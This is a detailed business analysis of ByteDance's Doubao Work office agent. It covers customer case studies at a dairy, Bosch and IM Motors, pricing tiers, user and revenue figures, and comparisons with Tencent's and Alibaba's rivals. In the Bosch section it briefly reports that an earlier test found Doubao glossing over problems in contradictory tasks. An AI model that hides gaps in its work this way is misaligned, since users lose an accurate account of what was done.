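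The saving of two working hours a day depends on how many false alarms the agent raises. If 70 of the 7,000 cows were ill, and the agent flagged 90% of those and 2% of the healthy ones, staff would get 63 correct alerts and about 139 false ones. At two minutes per cow, checking the false alerts alone would take more than four and a half hours. The old screening must have produced false alarms too, so a fair comparison needs the error rates of both methods.

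### Marketing material at Bloomage and supplier reviews at IM Motors

The reported result at Bloomage is a searchable library of marketing material. Without one, employees who need a product photo or an approved description usually look through folders or ask whoever made the last campaign. An agent can find material by its content, even if the file name is unhelpful. People still have to decide whether the material is fit to use, because an old poster may contain a product claim that the company can no longer support.

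This use is plausible, but a library helps only if employees find what they need in it and reuse it. Bloomage could measure this by timing 50 typical searches and counting how often the agent returns an outdated version.

IM Motors (智己汽车), an electric-car brand of the Shanghai carmaker SAIC, uses the AI coworker in joint reviews with its suppliers. Houxue Business reports that the AI coworker looks up past conclusions, records the discussion, divides the follow-up work into tasks and tracks them. IM Motors says that preparing the documents and earlier decisions for one agenda item used to take about half an hour and now takes five minutes, and that less work has to be redone.

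Houxue Business attributes these results to unnamed media reports and disclosures by the company. The same figures appeared on Sina Finance on 5 December in two articles, *研发团队用豆包AI同事，能帮忙整理评审材料吗？* and *跨部门对接太麻烦，豆包AI同事能省沟通成本不？*. Different accounts posted them three seconds apart, and both are labelled as AI-generated from public information. The articles show how one company's claim can produce several search results within days, but they are not evidence that the figures are right.

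According to both articles, the rework rate also fell by about 30%. This could mean a relative fall, such as from 30% of items to 21%, or a fall of 30 percentage points, such as from 50% to 20%. Without the number of items, readers also can't rule out chance, since a team that redid ten items last quarter and seven this quarter would report the same 30%.

*上汽与飞书达成集团层面合作* (Yicai, July 2026) reports that SAIC, IM Motors' parent company, reached a group-level agreement with Feishu, which IM Motors was already using. SAIC also planned bonuses and competitions for employees who solve business problems with AI. These incentives are a sensible way to find good uses for AI, but they also give employees a reason to report large savings.

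### Fault reports at Bosch

GeekPark's *博世用豆包工作* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people and the agent divide the work. It covers one research and development division at Bosch, whose engineers supply systems to several carmakers. When a customer found a fault during testing, a road trial or production, the details arrived in scattered messages across group and private chats. An engineer had to collect the project, software version, vehicle configuration, test conditions, time of the error and screenshots, then work out which colleague to ask. A meeting and a written report often followed. According to GeekPark, more than half a day could pass before anyone started analysing the fault.

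The new process uses both kinds of agent:

1. The engineer's personal agent checks private messages on a schedule and forwards anything about a fault to a dedicated group, under the engineer's name.
2. Each fault gets its own thread there, so material from different cases doesn't mix.
3. The AI coworker gathers the earlier messages, drafts a report with a Skill that contains the standard template, enters the fault in Feishu Base and reminds the engineer responsible.
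4. If the engineers hold a meeting to clarify the fault, the AI coworker listens and adds the new information to the report.
5. An engineer completes and checks the report before it goes to the customer.

Engineers still determine the cause, plan the tests and decide what to tell the customer. The finished report goes into the team's knowledge base, where the agent can search for similar faults, including ones handled by engineers who have since left. This may be more valuable than the faster drafting, because the engineers had rarely found time to record what they had learned.

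In one example, the agent marked the type of drive and the driving mode as still to be added, because the customer hadn't mentioned them. Engineers need gaps marked this way, since a guessed software version, for example, could send a colleague looking for the fault in the wrong code. This is also better than what Qi Yue found in June, when Doubao glossed over problems in contradictory tasks, although the template may have made the gaps obvious in this case.

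The project took a little over a week. The agent began work after a day, and the engineers spent the rest of the time telling it which reports were too long, which details to leave out and which descriptions were inaccurate. By early November it had handled 50 to 60 reports.

An unnamed engineer in GeekPark's article estimated that the drafts cover 70% to 80% of the content. The share of time saved is probably lower, because the missing part includes the judgements that take longest. GeekPark also gives the reports 70 to 80 points without explaining the scale. The article gives no measured time saving and mentions no report that went badly wrong, and all its illustrations come from Doubao Work. The steps it describes are plausible and useful to know, but it reads as promotion. 上观新闻 lists "Bosch China" among the AI coworker's users, which sounds like much more than one division.

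### What 3.5 hours a day is worth

Cutting Adopt A Cow's milk estimate from four hours to 30 minutes saves 3.5 hours a day, or 875 hours over 250 working days. If the company makes the estimate every day of the year, the total is about 1,278 hours.

These are gross figures, and the company hasn't published what it spends to achieve them. The table shows a possible first year, and every deduction in it is assumed.

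| Item | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Time saved on the estimate | 875 |
| Setup: two people for one week | −80 |
| Checking: 20 minutes a day | −83 |
| Correcting errors: one bad estimate a month, eight hours each | −96 |
| Updating rules and connectors: one hour a week for 50 weeks | −50 |
| **Left over** | **566** |

The company also has to pay for the AI credits the agent uses. If an hour of staff time costs 60 yuan, the remaining 566 hours are worth about 34,000 yuan (roughly $5,000). If the credits cost more than that, the agent would cost more than it saves in labour.

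The total depends most on how long checking takes. If an employee doesn't trust the estimate and spends an hour and a half a day checking it, only 274 hours are left. The reported 30 minutes may already include checking, which would raise the total to 649 hours.

Some of the four hours may also have been spent waiting. An employee who waited an hour for a farm to send its figures could do something else in the meantime, so the agent would have saved less labour than it appears. Even 875 hours is less than half of a full-time job, so the company probably can't cut a position. The gain then depends on what the employee does with the free time.

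Earlier warnings could easily be worth more than the hours saved. If raw milk costs 3 yuan a kilogram, a 30-tonne tanker holds 90,000 yuan of milk. Preventing the loss of one tanker a year would therefore be worth more than all 875 hours, which come to 52,500 yuan at the same hourly rate. Adopt A Cow must know how much milk it throws away, and figures for spoiled milk before and after would be more convincing than the time saving.

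### Why before-and-after figures can mislead

None of these cases is a failed deployment, but a company that gave up on the AI coworker after two weeks has little reason to publicise it. A thousand-odd companies took part in the trial, so even if only one in 20 had made large savings, ByteDance would have had about 50 success stories to choose from. ByteDance can presumably see in its usage data how many trial companies stopped using the agent, and that number would help a buyer more than another success story.

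The successful companies may also have been unusually well prepared. Zheng cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that only 4% of companies have data that AI systems can readily use. Adopt A Cow already kept daily records on each cow, so a dairy that keeps its records on paper probably wouldn't get the same result.

Another problem is that companies usually change their procedures when they introduce an agent. Bosch's engineers also got a single place for fault messages, a thread for each fault, a standard template and a shared list of open cases. A conscientious human assistant with the same template might have saved them much of the same time.

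SAIC itself has an example of what software and a new procedure can do without an agent. *拿下大半个车圈，飞书开始连接整条造车产业链* (2026), an article in the car publication Chedongxi (车东西), reports that SAIC and a parts supplier linked their development work through Feishu Project, a project management program. Changes, schedules and documents that the companies had exchanged by email and telephone now moved directly between their workspaces. Scheduling the whole plan, which has 187 main steps, took five minutes instead of one to two hours. Chedongxi credits the linked workflow and mentions no agent. This is also a customer's success story, told at a Feishu event, but the improvement is at least as large as the one IM Motors reports for its reviews.

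IM Motors could separate the two effects with a simple experiment. For two months, it could randomly assign agenda items to be prepared in the old way, with the new checklist alone, or with both the checklist and the agent. It would record the staff time for each item, including checking, and whether the item came back for rework. The difference between the checklist-only group and the group that also used the agent would be the agent's contribution. With 20 items in each group, the company could detect a drop in staff time from 30 minutes to five, but it would need far more items to confirm a 30% fall in rework.

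### Whether companies will keep paying

Houxue Business argues that companies will not pay for long for an AI coworker that uses many credits and only produces documents employees could have written themselves. It says they will renew only if they can measure that the AI reliably saves staff time or clearly speeds up a process.

Zhang Qingyuan, chief executive of Kingsoft Office, which sells a competing office product, illustrates the concern with a calculation that Zheng quotes. If a company's 100,000 employees each use $1,000 worth of tokens a month, the bill is $100 million a month, and the chief executive will ask what the money achieved. The $1,000 is hypothetical, not a price for Doubao Work. Adopt A Cow's 875 hours are worth about $7,800 a year at 60 yuan an hour, so spending $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, on tokens to save them would lose money unless the agent also saved milk.

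Companies pay for email and chat every year without calculating how many hours they save, and an agent could become just as routine. However, the AI coworker began moving to credit-based billing in November, so the finance department gets an exact monthly cost but only users' estimates of the benefit.

Houxue Business also suggests that the hidden costs of coordination, such as repeated questions and handovers between departments, may be the largest costs an agent could reduce. They are especially hard to measure. If a Bosch engineer finds a former colleague's solution in ten minutes, nobody knows how long the search would have taken without the agent.

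Adopt A Cow comes closest to showing the total time saved, because it reports how long a daily task took before and after. IM Motors gives a time per item but not the number of items. It would save 83 hours a year at 200 items and more than 2,000 hours at 5,000 items. For Bosch and Bloomage, there is not yet a saving from which to calculate a total.

Other Feishu customers have published results that a finance department would find more useful. The consumer goods company Hengan told ifanr that its AI coworker handles over 1,000 after-sales requests a day and responds in 30 seconds instead of about three minutes. If the time saved on each request were an employee's working time, it would add up to about 42 hours a day.

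Yicai's examples go further, though they date from July and concern earlier Feishu agents. A Foton truck factory forecast that it would avoid losses of nearly 2 million yuan a year. At the car brand Dongfeng eπ (东风奕派), the average time to deal with an equipment fault fell from ten minutes to four, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from about 70% to 95%. Both companies' figures are self-reported, but Dongfeng's cover accuracy as well as speed.

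None of the four Doubao Work customers has yet had to decide whether to renew after a full year of paying for the AI coworker. Bosch's engineers had produced most of their 50 to 60 reports before billing started.

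## Prices, users and revenue, compared with rival products

Individuals have been able to pay for Doubao Work, ByteDance's office agent, since June, and the prices they pay are public. Much less is known about what companies pay, although the only revenue figure ByteDance has published for the product is for revenue from companies.

### What individuals pay

ByteDance launched Doubao's paid edition on 24 June with three tiers. Long Yue gives the monthly prices and allowances, and Huxiu adds the yearly prices.

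| Tier | Per month | Per year | Allowance | Monthly price per unit of Standard allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 68 yuan | 688 yuan | At least five times the free allowance | 68 yuan |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 2,048 yuan | Four times Standard | 50 yuan |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 5,088 yuan | Ten times Standard | 50 yuan |

Upgrading to the Enhanced tier lowers the price per unit of work by about a quarter, but upgrading to Premium doesn't lower it further. Students can get the Standard tier for 38 yuan.

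Anyone who downloaded Doubao Work at its launch in August got these benefits free for 30 days. ByteDance had not then announced what the product would cost afterwards, eWeek reported. It later kept the June prices, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* (2026), a comparison of Doubao Work and Tencent's WorkBuddy.

Some early subscribers used up their allowance quickly. For *豆包收费背后*, Lu Yuqing (路雨晴, 2026) interviewed a blogger, identified by the pseudonym Qi Xuan, who bought the Standard tier on the first day to analyse articles from competing accounts. The paid version collected the articles several times faster than the free one, and Qi Xuan found no mistakes when checking by hand. But the allowance for office tasks covered only a few spreadsheets and then took several hours to refill.

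For someone with a deadline, the wait may matter more than the price. If the sales manager from the earlier example reaches the usage limit on Sunday evening, with the spreadsheets finished but not the slides, the manager has to pay for a higher tier or make the slides by hand.

Lu's other interviewees disagreed about the price. A chemistry teacher on a low salary found even 68 yuan painful, while an online seller on the 200-yuan tier estimated that Doubao brought in at least an extra 2,000 yuan a month by helping to write product reviews. Three people are too few to generalise from, and they were using the June edition. Since November, how long an allowance lasts has also depended on which model the user chooses. An allowance that covers twelve spreadsheets with a light model would cover only four with a model that uses credits three times as fast.

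Doubao's entry price is about half that of ChatGPT Plus, which Long puts at 135 yuan a month. Kimi, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, is cheaper, starting at 49 yuan, and several competing chatbots were still free in the summer. Huxiu reports that Chinese users would accept an average price of 48.3 yuan a month for AI. Its main criticism is that Doubao's paid functions, such as making slides and analysing data, were already standard elsewhere.

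Writers disagree about whether computing costs forced ByteDance to charge. Long cites a LatePost report that Doubao used tens of millions of yuan of computing power a day and earned less than one million. Huxiu concludes that charging was inevitable. According to Lu, ByteDance denied this to Caixin, while a person close to the company said that complex tasks need more computing power and therefore a paid service. Under both accounts, ByteDance needs to keep a subscriber who pays 68 yuan from using several hundred yuan of computing power, which it does with a limited allowance.

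### What companies pay

Companies buy a team or enterprise subscription and can add packages of AI credits. TMTPost describes this arrangement but gives no prices, so it is hard to tell whether an employee's access costs more or less than the 68 yuan an individual pays.

The AI coworker has been moving to the same credits since November. According to the Feishu help-centre text that Houxue Business cites, the coworker draws on a shared company pool, and the company can set a monthly limit. Newly activated companies get a free allowance valid for 14 days.

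A shared pool of credits suits an agent that serves a whole group, because nobody has to decide whose subscription to charge for each answer. But one department can use up credits that another was counting on. Suppose a company budgets 10,000 credits a month and the marketing team uses 7,000 in the first week to make videos with the agent. The warehouse team's nightly stock checks may then run out of credits before the month ends. The limit prevents an unexpected bill, but someone has to notice when the agent stops working.

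The 14-day trial is also short. A company that needs a week to set up its agent, as Bosch did, has about a week left to see how many credits its normal work uses, and that week may not include month-end tasks.

Feishu's help-centre article *Overview of Feishu AI benefits* (2025) gives an idea of how such credits work. It predates Doubao Work and lists the points used by Feishu's earlier AI functions. An answer from company knowledge used 20 points, while an answer from the web or the model alone used three. The enterprise plan included two million points a year for the whole organisation, enough for 100,000 answers from company knowledge, or about two a week for each employee in a company of 1,000. ByteDance may have changed these rates completely, but a similar difference today would make enterprise context, Doubao Work's main selling point, one of its more expensive features.

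Long reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI companies in general to move from charging per user to charging for usage or results. Credits are a step in this direction, but they charge for usage rather than results, so a company presumably pays both when the agent prepares a budget with errors and when it corrects them.

### Eight million daily users

ByteDance announced on 18 November that Doubao Work had passed eight million daily users and that annual recurring revenue from enterprise customers had passed 2 billion yuan, about $300 million. Both figures appeared on a poster, which ifeng Tech published that evening. Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026), in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*, and Lü Qian (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*, reported the same figures later that evening. None of the three reports includes a definition of either figure.

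The missing definition matters because people can also use Doubao Work inside Doubao's desktop version or Feishu. ByteDance may count someone who opens Doubao on a computer, clicks "Work" and asks for a synonym the same way it counts an accountant who uses the agent all day. ByteDance also hasn't said whether eight million was an average or the best day so far.

ByteDance's figure for daily users very probably includes free users, since the term normally covers everyone who uses a product. Free trials that began on launch day had ended by late September, but people who joined later could still have been in their free month when ByteDance published the figure.

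Data from research firms differs a great deal from the companies' own figures. Most of the data in this table comes from TMTPost.

| Measure | WorkBuddy | Doubao Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop visits in June (Analysys) | 20.97 million | Not yet released |
| Desktop visits in September (Analysys) | 85.34 million | 30.39 million |
| Monthly users (QuestMobile) | 32.35 million on three platforms | 2.05 million on PCs only |
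| Daily users in November (the companies) | Over 10 million | Over 8 million |

QuestMobile reports 2.05 million monthly users, apparently for September, while ByteDance reports eight million daily users. Since a product can't have fewer monthly users than daily users, both figures can be right only if use grew at least about fourfold in roughly two months or if the two organisations count users differently. Both are likely, because ByteDance was promoting the product heavily in the autumn and QuestMobile may count people who work inside the Doubao program as users of Doubao rather than Doubao Work.

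The visit counts support the same conclusion. Analysys counted 30.39 million visits to Doubao Work in September, or about one million a day, which is an eighth of the daily users ByteDance reported in November. It counted 85.34 million for WorkBuddy, or 2.8 million a day, just over a quarter of Tencent's figure. Analysys evidently misses a lot of the use of both products, and a larger share of Doubao Work's.

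At the launch, eWeek, citing Bloomberg, reported that WorkBuddy had 21 million monthly visits, which is almost certainly Analysys's June figure rounded up. In a July article, the Korean newspaper ETNews described the figure as traffic on the PC website and put it at about 8 million in March. Monthly visits can't be compared with eight million daily users, because one person who opens the site every working day makes more than 20 visits a month, so 21 million visits could come from one million people.

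Analysys also surveyed 1,200 users of office agents. Yicai's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026) reports that WorkBuddy was the most widely used in the previous three months, at 55%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen Office and Doubao Work. A survey avoids having to decide which program to count, and the sampling error here is about three percentage points. But Doubao Work may not have existed for the whole three months, which would put it at a disadvantage.

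In these sources, WorkBuddy has more users than Doubao Work, but the size of its lead varies. It is about 25% ahead by the companies' own figures, but had 2.8 times as many visits in September. TMTPost argues that the September data is a poor guide to Doubao Work, which had been out for only a few weeks. That is reasonable, though more recent figures from an outside firm would be better evidence than a poster.

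The market is large enough for both products to grow. AI office tools had 142 million monthly users in China in September, 50.6% more than a year earlier, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Kim Hyun-min (2026) in *中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환*.

### Two billion yuan a year

Two billion yuan a year equals about 2.45 million subscriptions at 68 yuan a month:

2,000,000,000 ÷ (68 × 12) ≈ 2,451,000

At 500 yuan a month, it would take about 333,000 subscriptions to bring in 2 billion yuan a year. This only illustrates the scale, because the 2 billion comes from enterprise customers, who may pay quite different prices. Individual subscriptions should come on top of that, but ByteDance had not disclosed their number or revenue when Lu wrote in July. Before Doubao Work existed, Morgan Stanley estimated that Doubao's subscriptions could bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year, depending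 mainly on whether 0.3% or 3% of users pay.

A company that signs up in November for 10,000 yuan a month immediately adds 120,000 yuan to annual recurring revenue, even if it cancels in January. Credits make the projection less certain, because a company that buys an extra package to finish one large project may never buy another. About half of paying companies combine a basic subscription with charges for extra use, according to the research firm iiMedia, cited by Yicai, so it matters whether ByteDance counts those charges as recurring.

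A larger uncertainty is how much of the 2 billion yuan comes from Feishu customers' existing contracts. Feishu's recurring revenue passed 3 billion yuan in 2025, and Doubao Work reached two-thirds of that in 85 days. Yicai and TMTPost both attribute much of this to Feishu's customer base.

Feishu's billing documents also make this more likely. According to TMTPost, they show that Feishu renamed its agent Aily "Doubao Work Partner" on 14 August, 11 days before Doubao Work launched. Companies already paying for Aily would therefore have had a product with "Doubao Work" in its name before the launch. Most new Feishu customers were also buying other AI functions by then, such as an assistant and automatic meeting notes, according to Zhidx.

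The counting rule could change the total. For example, a company might pay 1 million yuan a year for Feishu, buy 150,000 yuan of AI functions in May, and add a 100,000-yuan Doubao Work package in October.

| What ByteDance might count | Contribution to the figure |
| --- | --- |
| Only what the customer bought under the new name | 100,000 yuan |
| All of the customer's AI functions | 250,000 yuan |
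| The whole Feishu contract, because it now includes Doubao Work | 1,250,000 yuan |

The last method would be misleading, and there is no evidence that ByteDance used it. Counting all AI functions would be easier to defend, since customers use them through the new product, but the total would include some sales from before the launch. ByteDance could settle the question by publishing how much of the 2 billion yuan came from contracts signed after 25 August.

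ByteDance also says that more than 1,000 companies have connected to the AI coworker, according to TechNode. This number seems to include companies from the early trial, and it presumably counts a company with one agent the same as a company with fifty. If these 1,000 companies accounted for all 2 billion yuan of revenue, they would be paying an average of 2 million yuan each. It is more likely that many other companies pay for Doubao Work without using the AI coworker.

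### WorkBuddy, Qwen Office and Kuku AI

Doubao Work competes mainly with agents from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The rivals' models in this table are those Long listed in August, so later additions may be missing.

| | Models | Workplace platform | Monthly price for individuals | Latest usage figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Work (ByteDance) | Doubao, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and others | Feishu | 68, 200 or 500 yuan | Over 8 million daily users |
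| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | Hunyuan, GLM, MiniMax, Kimi, DeepSeek | WeCom, along with the chat app WeChat | 99, 199 or 999 yuan | Over 10 million daily users |
| Qwen Office (Alibaba) | Alibaba's Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek | DingTalk | Not given | No user total |
| Kuku AI (Baidu) | DeepSeek, GLM and others | None of its own; linked to Baidu's document library and cloud drive | Not given | Not given |

Outside models no longer set these products apart, because the lists now overlap heavily.

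TMTPost compares the prices of only two products, Doubao Work and WorkBuddy. Doubao Work costs about 30% less than WorkBuddy in the lowest tier and half as much in the top tier. The two companies measure usage differently, so these prices don't show which product is better value. To find out, a buyer would have to run the same tasks on both and see how much of each allowance is left.

Tencent has been more open about how it earns money from its agent, WorkBuddy. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that a light model attracts free users at low cost, and that some of them later subscribe and move to stronger models. One user spends 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue.

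Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) puts the annualised revenue of Tencent's WorkBuddy at over $500 million and that of Doubao Work at $300 million. But Tencent annualised the revenue of its latest seven days, and Yicai points out that a month is normally the shortest acceptable period. In a seven-day calculation, one unusual purchase of 1 million yuan adds 52 million yuan to the annual figure. The two totals also cover different customers, since Tencent includes individuals and ByteDance counts only companies.

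This makes it hard to confirm the claim in Caixin's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万* (2026) that WorkBuddy has more users but Doubao Work is better at making money. WorkBuddy is ahead on total revenue. Caixin may well be right about revenue from companies alone, but Tencent hasn't published how much of WorkBuddy's revenue comes from them. TMTPost reports that 60 of China's 100 largest companies are WorkBuddy customers, but that could mean anything from a small trial to use by every employee.

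Tencent also reported that WorkBuddy processes over 100 trillion tokens a day. Revenue of $500 million a year is about 9.2 million yuan a day, or roughly 0.09 yuan per million tokens. Free users account for some of those tokens, and light models are cheap to run, but paying users have to cover the cost of every token. Leiphone's (雷峰网) *苦战三个月，AI办公经得起财报检验吗？* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks office AI still costs the large companies more than it brings in. ByteDance has published no comparable token figure for Doubao Work.

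Qwen Office is the most similar to Doubao Work, because Alibaba also owns a workplace platform, DingTalk, and can sell the agent to companies already on it. Alibaba formed Qwen Office in August from three earlier agents, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun. DingTalk's command-line interface has more than 160 commands in 18 modules, according to Zhidx, while Feishu's covers 767 functions, although a command and a function may not be equivalent. Alibaba's latest results do not include separate revenue for Qwen Office. In the Analysys survey, 88% of those who mainly use Qwen Office said they use it often, close to WorkBuddy's 92%.

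Baidu is taking a different approach with Kuku AI, selling the enterprise version to small and medium-sized companies first. Wang Ying, who runs the Baidu division responsible for it, told Leiphone that these companies decide faster. Large companies have better data, but they would have to rebuild systems they have already paid for. Baidu may also have chosen this strategy partly out of necessity, because it has no large workplace platform to sell through.

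### How far Feishu's advantage reaches

According to an industry insider quoted by Yicai, employees adopt WorkBuddy on their own and their employer notices later, while ByteDance and Alibaba sell to the employer through Feishu and DingTalk. Selling to employers should bring ByteDance larger contracts sooner, because a company that buys for 2,000 employees pays for them before most have tried the product. For the same reason, revenue is a weaker sign that employees like the product.

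CFi.CN's *豆包工作ARR破20亿 飞书+火山引擎协同加速变现* (2026) summarises the most optimistic assessment, from a broker it does not name. The broker credits ByteDance with three strengths: Doubao's nearly 200 million consumer users, some of whom may start paying to use it for work, Feishu's existing customers, and Volcano Engine's sales force. In the long run, the broker expects model quality to decide the competition. A strategic investor at one of the large companies gave Leiphone a related reason: outside models are too expensive for ordinary users to pay for, so each company will eventually have to rely on its own. If that is right, the choice of outside models may matter less to Doubao Work's future than the price and quality of Doubao's next model.

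Leiphone reports that suppliers increasingly send engineers to corporate customers' offices to connect the agent to existing systems, and that ByteDance generally does this itself for its largest customers. Smaller customers often go to outside partners. A reseller told Leiphone that business owners want to see results before they pay. Annual recurring revenue doesn't subtract the engineers' salaries, so a contract that adds to the 2 billion yuan can still lose money in its first year.

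TMTPost cites a survey by the research firm IDC that found only 18% of Chinese companies had made agents part of their core business processes. ByteDance can read this as room to grow, but TMTPost infers that spending is concentrated among large companies and that smaller ones, which watch every expense, are the real test. It wants to see whether users stay after the free benefits end, whether companies renew, and whether margins improve as use increases, none of which can be determined from the November figures.

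Analysts disagree about how much this business is worth. A hedge fund researcher calculated for Leiphone that if half of China's 200 million office workers paid 1,000 yuan a year, the market would be worth 100 billion yuan, and a company with a 30% share and a 30% profit margin would make a profit of 9 billion yuan. The assumed price is close to that of Doubao's Standard tier, which costs 816 yuan a year when paid monthly. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan would be 2% of that market. The researcher considers a 9 billion yuan profit modest for companies of this size, but the calculation leaves out the additional sales of cloud computing and models that agents generate.

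Doubao Work's integration with Feishu mostly benefits companies that already use Feishu. A company that has used DingTalk for years has its chats, approvals and staff directory there. If it buys Doubao Work, the agent can't look up which review is scheduled for Thursday as easily as it could in Feishu, and an AI coworker with a Feishu identity can't simply join a DingTalk group.

The company could move to Feishu, but it would have to transfer its documents, rebuild its approval processes and retrain 2,000 people. If this took only five hours per employee, it would take 10,000 hours in total, more than eleven times what Adopt A Cow's faster milk estimate would save in a year. The company could use Qwen Office without moving. Similarly, a company on WeCom could stay there and use WorkBuddy, which lets users send finished files straight back to their WeCom groups.

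Yicai Global's *China's Office Agents Rivalry Shifts From Desktop to Enterprise Market* (2026) predicts that the suppliers whose agents best understand a company's processes will win. That gives ByteDance a head start with companies already on Feishu, and the same barriers to switching help it keep them. To win over a DingTalk customer, Doubao Work would have to be enough better than Qwen Office to justify the move. The only published test of both on the same tasks is SuperCLUE's October comparison, in which Doubao Work led by about seven points out of 100.
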